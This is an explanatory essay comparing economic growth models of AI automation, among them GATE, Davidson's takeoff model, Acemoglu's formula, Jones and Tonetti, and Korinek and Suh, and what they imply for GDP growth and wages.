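Even if AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in three years, the economy may not grow 30% a year. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that an unlimited supply of cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same, because cognitive labor can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. A fourfold rise would still allow about five years of growth at 30%. He considers the framework more reliable for AI's capabilities than for its economic effects, because it leaves out delays between developing AI and using it.

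### GATE, step by step

*GATE* (Erdil et al., 2025), from Epoch AI, models the loop all the way to world output. An imaginary planner makes every investment decision, aiming to maximize people's consumption over the long run, with the value of future consumption discounted by 5% a year. By default, the planner knows exactly how computing power will translate into automation. Each simulated year works roughly as follows.

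1. The planner divides world output, which starts at $110 trillion, between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, research on hardware and research on software.
2. Spending on hardware adds to the stock of computing power. Research makes new hardware cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Better algorithms improve every computer in use, while better hardware designs only improve new ones.
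3. The planner splits the effective compute between training better AI and running existing AI.
4. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Using more computing power while the AI works can extend the list a little. A hundredfold increase there has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.
5. The computing power left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" each automated task gets.
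6. Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce the next year's output, and the planner divides it up again.

The fourth step contains the assumption that most clearly separates these models from Acemoglu's. AI takes over no new tasks until effective compute reaches a lower threshold, and it can do every task once effective compute passes an upper one. Between the thresholds, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks. If the thresholds are four orders of magnitude apart, as in Davidson's best guess, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Evidence on AI progress is needed to tell whether automation really proceeds this regularly.

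The fifth step explains why the planner wants so much hardware. GATE's default settings assume that replacing one person at the easiest task takes 10^15 operations a year, based on software that reads printed characters. The hardest task takes a billion times as many, based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computation that the paper adjusts upward. The computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 would therefore supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task but only 10,000 for the hardest.

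| Input to GATE | Default | Range | Basis for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 | published estimates for capital and labor |
| Exponent on ordinary capital | 0.35 | 0.2–0.6 | capital's share of income |
| Initial spending on computing hardware | $200 billion a year | $50–800 billion | spending by large AI firms in 2024 |
| Largest training run so far | 5 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra |
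| Operations a year to replace a worker, easiest task | 10^15 | 10^13–10^17 | character recognition |
| Extra operations for the hardest task | a billion times more | 10 million to 100 billion times more | the human brain |
| Yearly loss of computing hardware | 30% | fixed | chip failures in one supercomputer |

Some of these numbers have better support than others. Initial spending is close to something people can observe. The elasticity comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labor, which isn't the same as how easily one task replaces another. The limit on how much algorithms can improve is mostly guesswork, and the paper gives it as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another.

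GATE does limit how fast the world can build. Chip factories take about two years to go from construction to production, so the price of hardware rises steeply when the planner buys a lot of it at once. With the default settings, adding as much computing hardware in one year as the world already has raises the price per unit to ten times normal, and adding twice as much raises it to 39 times normal. GATE also caps total computing power, because computers give off heat. The default cap is ten orders of magnitude above the computing power used to run AI at the start, so it does not slow growth in the early years.

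In GATE, the technology that the rest of the economy uses never improves. AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms only indirectly, by enlarging the economy that pays for it, and it discovers no new drugs or materials. So GATE's high growth rates come from adding digital workers and capital, as in the constant-returns calculation, while hardware and software get cheaper. After full automation, growth in models of this kind levels off. The paper leaves out wider research because including it would often send output towards infinity, which makes it hard to work out the planner's best choice.

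### What GATE predicts

Three months after the model came out, Epoch published its own reassessment, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). It reports that world output grows by 23% in 2027 on the model's default settings. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50 and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that so little automation was enough for such fast growth, and they think 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely.

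The speed of automation explains much of this result. Suppose AI goes from doing nothing to doing 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities, and people move to the other 70%. With GATE's elasticity, output rises by about 80% before anyone builds new capital. If this takes three years, growth averages 22% a year. If it takes 20 years, growth averages 3% a year, or a little under 5% if the capital stock grows in proportion. So "20% growth at 30% automation" requires AI to reach 30% of tasks within a few years.

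In GATE the world gets there quickly because it invests so much. The planner puts about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, which is nearly a quarter of world output and 125 times the initial hardware spending in the table. By comparison, Stargate, OpenAI's plan for data centers, was a commitment of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from their work, so if AI could do all of that work, spending half that amount once to bring the date forward could be worthwhile.

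Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons why real investors spend so much less. AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the value they create, or fear regulation and special taxes. Investors may be unsure what it will cost to automate physical work, or may be slow to believe in such a large change. GATE could also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't say which explanation matters most, but they conclude that the world is probably investing too little. They also note that possible harms from AI count against investing more.

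That conclusion seems too favorable to the model. GATE's prediction for investment in 2025 is one of the few that could be checked immediately, and it was wrong by a factor of at least 50. Investors could all be making a huge mistake, but the error is at least as likely to come from the model's assumption that a single planner knows full automation will work. GATE's dates for very fast growth depend on this investment, so they are less reliable than the more general result that growth would be high if automation were fast.

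### Which frictions make a difference

Potlogea and Ho tested three additions to the model, all switched off by default, to see what would bring the results closer to reality.

In the first, called the R&D wedge, the planner underestimates the returns to research tenfold, to reflect the fact that real companies can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. This barely changes initial investment, presumably because most early spending goes to hardware.

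The second addition is uncertainty about how much AI can automate. The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually automate all of them. Together, the two additions cut initial investment in AI from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion.

The third addition stops people from changing tasks, so anyone whose task AI takes over leaves the workforce for good. This assumption is harsher than any real labor market. In the example where AI takes over 30% of tasks, it reduces the output gain before any new investment from about 80% to about 43%.

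With all three additions switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. On the default settings, growth is more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. With the additions, explosive growth still occurs, but only around the point where AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho publish growth rates only for the three additions together, so it isn't clear how much each one slows growth. They also report that making tasks much harder to substitute for one another usually doesn't prevent explosive growth.

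This robustness is limited because the model has full automation built in. Even when the planner is uncertain, the *GATE* paper assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Uncertainty delays investment, but the pessimistic possibility never comes true. Once AI can do everything, no task is left to hold output back, and the model becomes a version of the calculation in which an economy can build all of its labor. The additions therefore test how the economy behaves on the way to full automation, but not what happens if people keep doing some tasks permanently.

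The similarity between GATE and Davidson's model isn't independent confirmation. GATE takes the FLOP gap from Davidson, and Epoch coded his model and ran its simulations, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. The two models treat physical work and the wider economy differently, but both assume that enough effective compute will automate everything within their scope.

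### What the model leaves out

The GATE paper lists many of the model's omissions. GATE places all tasks on one scale of difficulty, although AI has made slower progress on physical work than on office work. It assumes that no new tasks appear, and it leaves out prices, wages, competition between companies and the supply of training data. It also leaves out delays within training runs. Some training steps have to happen one after another, and moving data between chips takes time. These delays could severely limit training beyond roughly 10^28 to 10^31 operations, however many chips a company buys.

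The standard simulations also leave out regulation. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, but no law stops AI from doing a job it can do. The paper gives lawyers and judges as examples of occupations that governments might protect, and suggests adding such rules to a later version. In the model, a protected occupation would have the same effect as a task that AI can't perform.

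Erdil and Besiroglu had already considered regulation in their review and think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI, and training it would get cheaper, so restrictions would require closer and closer surveillance worldwide. They compare the problem with controlling nuclear weapons, where international agreements have worked imperfectly. They also describe how England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s until England dropped the policy in the 1840s.

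But Erdil and Besiroglu are writing about the rest of the century, and they accept that regulation could delay AI's effects. A delay of 15 years would hardly matter to their argument, but it would make a forecast of 30% growth by 2035 wrong. The English example concerns exports, so it is weak evidence about whether a country can keep a technology out of its own courts and hospitals.

According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's critics disagree about whether it is too aggressive or too cautious. Skeptics complain that it leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy and doesn't treat robots separately. They also say that companies with market power might limit the supply of digital workers to keep prices high. Some AI researchers find the model far too cautious. They expect AI to improve its own algorithms so quickly that its abilities would grow explosively without much new hardware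 or economic growth. GATE can reproduce this only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year. These researchers could also object that GATE leaves out AI's effect on all other research.

Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. They argue against putting the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%. They are also reluctant to keep adding obstacles to the model, because at some point they would be forcing it to give the answer they wanted. This is a fair worry, but choosing which obstacles to leave out shapes the answer just as much.

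GATE's omissions probably make its growth rates too high for the next decade. Slow adoption, a shortage of robots and legal restrictions would hold growth back from the start, whereas faster research across the economy would matter most later, once AI could do much of the research and people had put the discoveries to use. The omissions could therefore make GATE's growth rates too low for the decades after full automation, if that ever happens.

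## Should the share of automated tasks rise with computing power?

Acemoglu's forecast assumes that AI affects 4.6% of the economy no matter how capable it becomes, whereas in GATE, AI can eventually do every task if people keep buying chips. Other growth models set the pace of automation differently, and this choice explains much of the gap between the models' forecasts.

### Four ways to set the pace

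Jones and Tonetti (2026) offer the main alternative to both in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Automation is therefore endogenous, as in GATE, but computing power has no special role. They base the pace of automation on their estimate of how fast US businesses have automated since 1950.

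| Model | What determines the share of tasks that machines do |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | The share stays at what two studies from 2024 imply AI could profitably do. |
| Aghion and Bunel | Exposure stays the same, but cheaper computing makes more of the exposed tasks worth automating. |
| Korinek and colleagues | The modelers choose a share for 2030 in each scenario. |
| Korinek and Suh | An index of what machines can do rises at a rate that the modelers choose. |
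| Jones and Tonetti | Research improves machines, at a pace that matches past US automation. |
| Davidson | AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows, which depends on investment. |
| *GATE* | Effective compute also determines the share, and a planner chooses the investment. |

If the share of automated tasks is fixed, AI gives the economy only a one-time gain of limited size. If modelers instead choose a path for the share over time, they can get almost any growth rate, depending on the path. Korinek and Suh get growth of 18% a year partly because they assume a path that ends in full automation. Models like theirs are useful for working out what would follow from fast automation, but not whether to expect it. They also have no feedback from AI investment to automation, so a boom or slump in investment doesn't change when tasks are automated.

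Endogenous automation adds this feedback, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, whereas growth in GATE reaches 30% by 2035. Part of the difference comes from how strongly the tasks not yet automated limit output in each model. But when Jones and Tonetti assume that the whole economy automates like the computer industry, and change nothing else of substance, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. The evidence for the pace of automation therefore matters more than whether the model generates that pace itself.

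### Adding compute to Acemoglu's formula

A simple example shows how much a forecast can change when coverage grows. Suppose that labor's share of costs in Acemoglu's formula stays at 53.5%, but the share of GDP in affected tasks and the labor saving both rise with effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold every two years, as in the simple version of Davidson's calculation. This pace is slower than the recent trend, which leaves some room for a slowdown. Training compute alone has been doubling about every six months, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*.

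Two more assumptions connect compute to the economy. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the time that people need for an affected task by 6%, and it adds five percentage points to the share of GDP in affected tasks. The 6% comes from Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, although his estimate for compute alone is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Nobody has measured how much the share of GDP rises, so the five points are only an assumption.

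A decade brings five tenfold increases. Coverage rises by 2.5 points a year, from 4.6% to 29.6%, and the labor saving rises from 27% to 46%. The formula then gives

0.296 × 0.464 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0735

TFP is therefore about 7.4% higher after ten years, compared with 0.66% when nothing rises. Other assumptions about coverage give very different totals.

| Points of GDP added by each tenfold increase | Share of GDP affected after ten years | TFP gain if the labor saving stays at 27% | TFP gain if it rises to 46% |
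|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 7.9% | 13.6% |
| 24 | 100%, after eight years | 14.4% | 24.8% |

The last row uses GATE's mapping with Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase in computing power automates a quarter of the remaining tasks. Coverage has a far larger effect across the rows than the saving on each task.

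Merali estimates that AI will raise US productivity by 20% in ten years. He keeps the share of tasks exposed to AI at 19.9% and lets only the savings on those tasks improve. But he mistakenly multiplies by the 175% increase in output per hour that he expects from people using AI by the middle of the decade, while the formula needs the percentage fall in cost. Producing 175% more per hour means each task takes 64% less time, and using that figure gives a total gain of about 7%.

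Even this corrected figure is about ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because it assumes AI will affect a larger share of tasks. Merali drops Acemoglu's assumption that firms can profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks, because language models cost so little to run. In his earlier experiment with 300 translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the AI cost less than a dollar in total. That is a good reason to doubt the 23% figure, which is based on computer vision, where firms may have to buy cameras. Acemoglu's point about other costs still applies, though.

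The formula becomes less accurate as coverage grows. With an elasticity of one half, it gives a gain of 7.4% in the five-point row, which is close enough to the exact 8.4% for a rough forecast. In the last row it gives 25%, but the exact gain is 33%.

A bigger problem is that the formula has no feedback from output to investment. Unlike in GATE, each task gets cheaper only once, and none of the extra output is invested in new hardware. This is why even the last row adds only two or three points a year to growth. Rising coverage can raise a forecast from less than 1% in a decade to 7% or 25%, but growth of 30% a year also requires workers that the economy can mass-produce. The formula is therefore unsuitable once AI can do many tasks alone and in large quantities, even if coverage is still well below 100%.

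### Why compute belongs in the forecast

AI's abilities have grown alongside computing power for years, so a ten-year forecast that assumes those abilities stay fixed leaves out a strong trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this progress by timing skilled people on software tasks and finding the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that this time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

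METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer show how fast the best models are improving. The shorter horizons are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for the horizon at 80% success. In METR's earlier measurements, requiring 80% success reduced GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 26 minutes.

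Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, doesn't have the same ceiling. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* show the best score rising from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. So the score has risen by similar amounts each year while compute has multiplied. GATE assumes that automation follows the same pattern, although a point on the index doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work.

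These trends don't prove that compute causes the progress, because better algorithms arrived over the same years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the main difference is compute. Time horizons, which they mostly estimated from other benchmarks, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. The rise leveled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because their developers didn't increase the training data along with the model size. The result supports a causal link between compute and progress, though two families are not much evidence.

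More compute also seems to help with the work Acemoglu calls hard, on which he expects AI to be about average. AI Frontiers contrasts his view with Korinek's, which is that tasks lie on a continuum of difficulty and AI will gradually manage harder ones as it scales. Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers supports Korinek. Experts graded answers to analytical and writing tasks on a seven-point scale. When AI worked alone, each tenfold increase in training compute raised its grade by half a point. The best models scored above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. The tasks were short and had clear instructions, so the result may not hold for work such as diagnosing a patient or hiring someone.

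### Why the mapping is so uncertain

Better scores and longer tasks don't measure shares of GDP. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. It covered more than 6,000 of the tasks in the O\*NET database, and workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept an AI's answer without edits. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. If that trend continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

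Their results support a rising share, but also show why doubling times can mislead. In their data, a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, so a modest improvement on all tasks lets AI handle much longer ones at the same success rate. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend, yet the success rate itself rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

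Estimating the share of tasks AI can do from its time horizon requires a further assumption. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes that tasks get rarer in proportion to their length, so that half as many tasks take at least two hours as take at least one. Each doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI goes from being able to do half of an industry's tasks to 97% of them in two years. The post calls the assumption "not really justified" and notes that it ignores the time firms need to adopt AI.

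The connection looks much weaker in the data from Mertens and colleagues. AI's failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, and in that time the length of task AI can complete doubles ten to twelve times. The comparison is loose, because a failure rate isn't the same as the share of tasks that AI can't do. Still, one plausible mapping needs a single doubling to halve that share, while the nearest available data suggest ten or more, so forecasters can't infer the share from time horizons alone.

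Even a 97% success rate on these tasks would leave out much of the economy, because Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical work and kept only tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time, by GPT-4's estimate. An employer also can't hand over a task completely if AI gets it right 70% of the time and somebody has to find the errors.

Merali found another gap between what models can do and what people produce with them. People who worked with AI got grades of about 4.3 out of 7 whichever model they used, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. More compute sped up their work without improving its quality. This finding is a problem for forecasts in which AI assists people. It matters less for GATE, where AI takes over whole tasks, and it could even make full automation more attractive to firms.

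The *GATE* paper acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much compute separates the first automated tasks from the last. It assumes that the share of automated tasks rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute because this is easy to work with. Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the right curve, but users can replace the line with any other shape, such as one that rises quickly for office work and then flattens for years until robots are ready.

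Compute can't keep growing at its recent pace forever either. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which the company's compute grows more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Their model assumes that AI researchers can't improve algorithms rapidly without more computing power, so takeoff modelers who expect them to do so would reject the delays.

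The feedback in GATE lets compute keep growing after today's companies run out of money, but only if the economy grows quickly first. If early automation adds little to output, investors have less reason and less money to fund the next tenfold increase in compute. A forecast that extends the compute trend for ten years without accounting for how it would be funded therefore assumes some of the economic growth it is meant to predict.

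### Seventy years of automation or five years of AI?

The two groups also disagree about which historical trend to extrapolate. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. They point out that papers on explosive growth mostly describe theoretical possibilities, while theirs measures automation in real industries.

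Their measurement is rougher than this contrast suggests. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one over the years, a step they call "heroic". The results depend heavily on these judgments. If automation happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 for private business as a whole.

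Critics object more to the period Jones's data cover than to his method. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, notes that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have affected them much. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another. Earlier machines did one job each, so their history may be a poor guide to machines that can learn many. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that the last three to five years may have changed relationships that are fixed in the model, such as how much new knowledge a given amount of research produces.

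Economists can reply that exponential growth in computing power has not produced fast automation before. According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, the share of tasks that machines do has grown slowly and steadily for 80 years, while computers improved by about 40% a year under Moore's law. Anyone who forecasts from the last five years has to explain why more computing power would now have a much larger effect.

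In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks done by machines rose from 55% in 1975 to 81% in 2023, or 26 points. Computers improved by 40% a year, which adds up to seven orders of magnitude over those years. By this rough calculation, each tenfold improvement came with a little under four points of automation. The figure would be smaller if we counted the growth in the number of computers or left out tasks that firms automated without them. GATE's mapping with a gap of four orders of magnitude adds about 24 points per tenfold improvement, more than six times as much. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the historical one counts tasks that any kind of machine has taken over, while GATE's counts tasks that AI could do. Still, the five-point row in the earlier table is close to the historical pattern, and the last row departs sharply from it.

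AI's ability to learn many kinds of tasks is a good reason to expect more than four points, but it isn't enough to determine whether to expect six or 24. A ten-year forecast needs both the recent data, which are better evidence of how fast AI is improving, and the long record, which is better evidence of how slowly firms have turned better machines into automated work. So it seems a mistake either to hold coverage at 4.6% or to choose one steep curve and report a single date.

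Jones and Tonetti partly allow for a break by including the version based on the computer industry. They treat that version and the historical one as extremes and expect the transition to mix the two. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* considers even the faster version too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That prediction depends on robots matching a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. The paper gets this date by extending METR's trend for software tasks to physical ones, but METR's data can't show whether robots are improving at the same rate.

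## Do the tasks that only people can do ever run out?

GATE and Davidson's model both assume that enough computing power will eventually let AI do every task they cover. Korinek and Suh leave the question open and calculate what would happen to output and wages both if the tasks only people can do ran out and if they never did.

### Ranking tasks by complexity

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold called the automation index, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. At the start, machines do 61% of tasks, which gives workers about two-thirds of national income.

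In one version of the model, the hardest task that people can do needs a finite amount of computation, so machines become able to do it on a definite date. Until then, machines take over the same number of tasks with each tenfold rise in the index, as in GATE.

In the other version, the ranking continues endlessly to harder and harder tasks. Each tenfold rise in the index automates the same fraction of the tasks people still do. If that fraction is 20%, people's share of tasks falls from 39% to 31%, then to 25% and 20%, but never reaches zero.

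The paper simulates four scenarios.

| Scenario | Complexity of tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | endless tail | grows about 2% a year | grow almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | ceiling, reached in 20 years | settles at 18% growth a year | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | ceiling, reached in 5 years | takes off sooner, to the same 18% | collapse after about 3 years |
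| Bout of automation | many tasks automated quickly, then an endless tail | fast at first, then limited by the slow tail | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the 20 and 5 years match the long and short ends of AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of the time until AGI. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three scenarios more than a 10% chance.

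### How fast output grows

People who cite this paper report its growth figures differently. AI Frontiers correctly gives the steady rate of 18% a year as the top of the range. Others attribute to it GDP gains of 100% and 300% over ten years. The text of the March 2024 version doesn't state either total, but they would mean average growth of about 7% and 15% a year. All of these figures are high. Even the upper limit on growth in the main model is several times any growth rate a rich country has sustained, though the fact that there is a limit may be why some readers consider the paper cautious.

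The 18% growth rate comes from building up capital once machines can do everything. Each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and households end up saving 56% of output. The capital stock therefore grows by 28% a year before depreciation and 18% after it. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output instead of 0.5, and nothing else changed, growth would settle at only 8%.

Growth is slow in the business-as-usual scenario because Korinek and Suh assume that machines take over only 1% of people's remaining tasks each year, not because people always keep some tasks. If machines took over tasks faster, their formulas would give very different results, even though people would still always keep some.

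| People's remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| more than 18% | 18% | none, after a collapse |

In the first three rows, output grows twice as fast as human tasks disappear. If the number of tasks left to people halves, twice as many people can work on each one. With an elasticity of one half and plenty of capital, output can then quadruple. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people's share of tasks has historically shrunk by 1.7% a year, which would give annual growth of 3.4% in this model.

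Above 9%, the economy can't build capital fast enough to make full use of the newly automated tasks, so growth stays at 18% and wages fall behind. (The paper has workers' share of income rising to 100% in the middle range. This looks like a misprint, because if output grows by 18% a year and wages by 12%, the share falls towards zero.)

The thickness of the tail matters because it helps set this pace. With a thick tail, many tasks are extremely complex, so a given rise in the index automates few of them. A slower rise in the index also slows automation, so how quickly people lose tasks depends on both. This is why the paper's two abstracts look different. One says wages can rise forever if the tail is thick enough, while the abstract on the NBER's site says they can if automation is slow enough.

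Human tasks can therefore last forever in an economy that grows by 18% a year. Over the next decade, the pace of automation also matters much more than whether it has a ceiling. After ten years, machines do about 65% of tasks in the business-as-usual scenario and 80% in the baseline AGI scenario, so only people can do some tasks in both. Forecasters could agree that AI will eventually do every task and still disagree widely about growth in 2035.

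### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Automation pushes wages in opposite directions. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But displaced workers must compete for the remaining tasks, which makes labor less scarce. The first effect is stronger when capital is plentiful, and the second grows as fewer tasks remain, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

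With their starting values, if machines go from doing 61% of tasks to 80% and the capital stock doesn't grow, wages fall by 56%. If the capital stock triples in the meantime, wages rise by 91%. At 90% automation, wages are about a quarter below their starting level even with triple the capital. When machines can do every task, wages are 64% lower than at the start, however much capital there is.

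Wages collapse before full automation because the tasks that only people can do no longer employ everyone. Some people then have to work on tasks that machines also do, for what a machine would cost, and competition pulls everyone else's pay down to the same level. The drop can be sudden. In another of the paper's examples, capital is ten times as abundant as labor and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines do 91%. Rising wages in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

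The model has a single household that owns all the capital, so its total income keeps growing while its wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and many own almost none. People also differ in skill, and when Korinek and Suh allow for this, the least skilled lose their advantage over machines first. If the tail is endless, a shrinking group at the top may earn more and more while nearly everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

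If chips are scarce and firms can't turn existing equipment into computers, a sudden advance in AI has no effect on wages until firms build the hardware. Wages then fall as computing power accumulates and recover once people have moved out of the automated tasks.

Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. If 10% of income goes to minerals or land, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, and people lose their advantage over machines after 25 years, even though there are always some tasks left that machines can't do. Growth eventually stops too, since the main model has no technological progress apart from automation.

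Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, doubt that natural resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future. These resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. They find that full automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold if resources received 5% of income and technology improved steadily.

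Wages could also recover after a collapse. The wage floor in Korinek and Suh's model rises with technology, so if AI speeds up research, even people who compete directly with machines earn more. Trammell and Korinek are less sure that better technology helps workers. If robots improve much faster than everything else, people may invest in robots instead of the equipment that makes workers productive. Wages could therefore rise or fall under explosive growth.

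### Will there always be new work for people?

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) makes the best-known argument that human work need not run out. In their model, automation takes tasks away from people, but the economy also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. If new tasks appear fast enough, labor can keep its share of income indefinitely. Korinek includes a similar process in his most conservative scenario, where displaced workers move to new jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones.

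This can continue only if people are better than machines at the new tasks, at least for a while. AGI would also be able to do the new tasks, so the argument holds during a long period of partial automation but not after it.

The main argument for a ceiling is that human brains do all of today's human tasks with a finite amount of computation, so some finite amount should be enough for a machine to do even the hardest of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the tail of tasks is endless, but it doesn't show when machines will be able to do them all or what those machines will cost. If machines don't reach the ceiling until 2150, a forecast for 2035 should be almost the same as if there were no ceiling.

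The high cost of machines may not protect human work for long either. Trammell and Korinek point out that if somebody can build a machine that does all human work at some price, firms will eventually find it worth buying as growth raises wages, even if the machine never gets cheaper.

Some work might remain human because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. They compare people with horses and sailboats, which do a much smaller share of tasks than they once did, although total spending on them hasn't approached zero. The comparison supports the view that some demand for people will survive, but it gives little reason to expect that demand to be large.

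Governments could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give judges, lawmakers and priests as examples of "nostalgic jobs", which society may prefer to leave to people even after machines can do them. They doubt that all such preferences would last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer and more consistent than human ones, it might become hard to justify leaving cases to error-prone humans.

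To find out how much output would be lost by protecting wages, Korinek and Suh imagine a planner who slows automation in the baseline AGI scenario to make wages grow as fast as possible. The planner doesn't intervene until year 14. From then on, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have produced with full automation.

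### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo, who helped develop the new-tasks argument, has since modeled what happens if machines do catch up. (He also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) assumes that AI can do any task with enough compute, and that compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, because output can't keep rising unless the economy does more of it or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. Hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may belong here.

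In the long run, AI takes part in all the bottleneck work, since otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an economy with ever more compute. People may keep some supplementary work indefinitely. If there is no such work, output is eventually

output = output per unit of compute × (machines' compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

After AGI, people and machines no longer need each other to produce output, and their contributions simply add up. This also determines wages. Suppose the computing power needed to do an accountant's job could earn $80,000 a year elsewhere. Employing her frees that computing power, so she is worth $80,000 a year to the economy. If she asked for more, a firm would use the computers instead. Supplementary work that stays human pays less than it would cost to automate, because otherwise firms would automate it.

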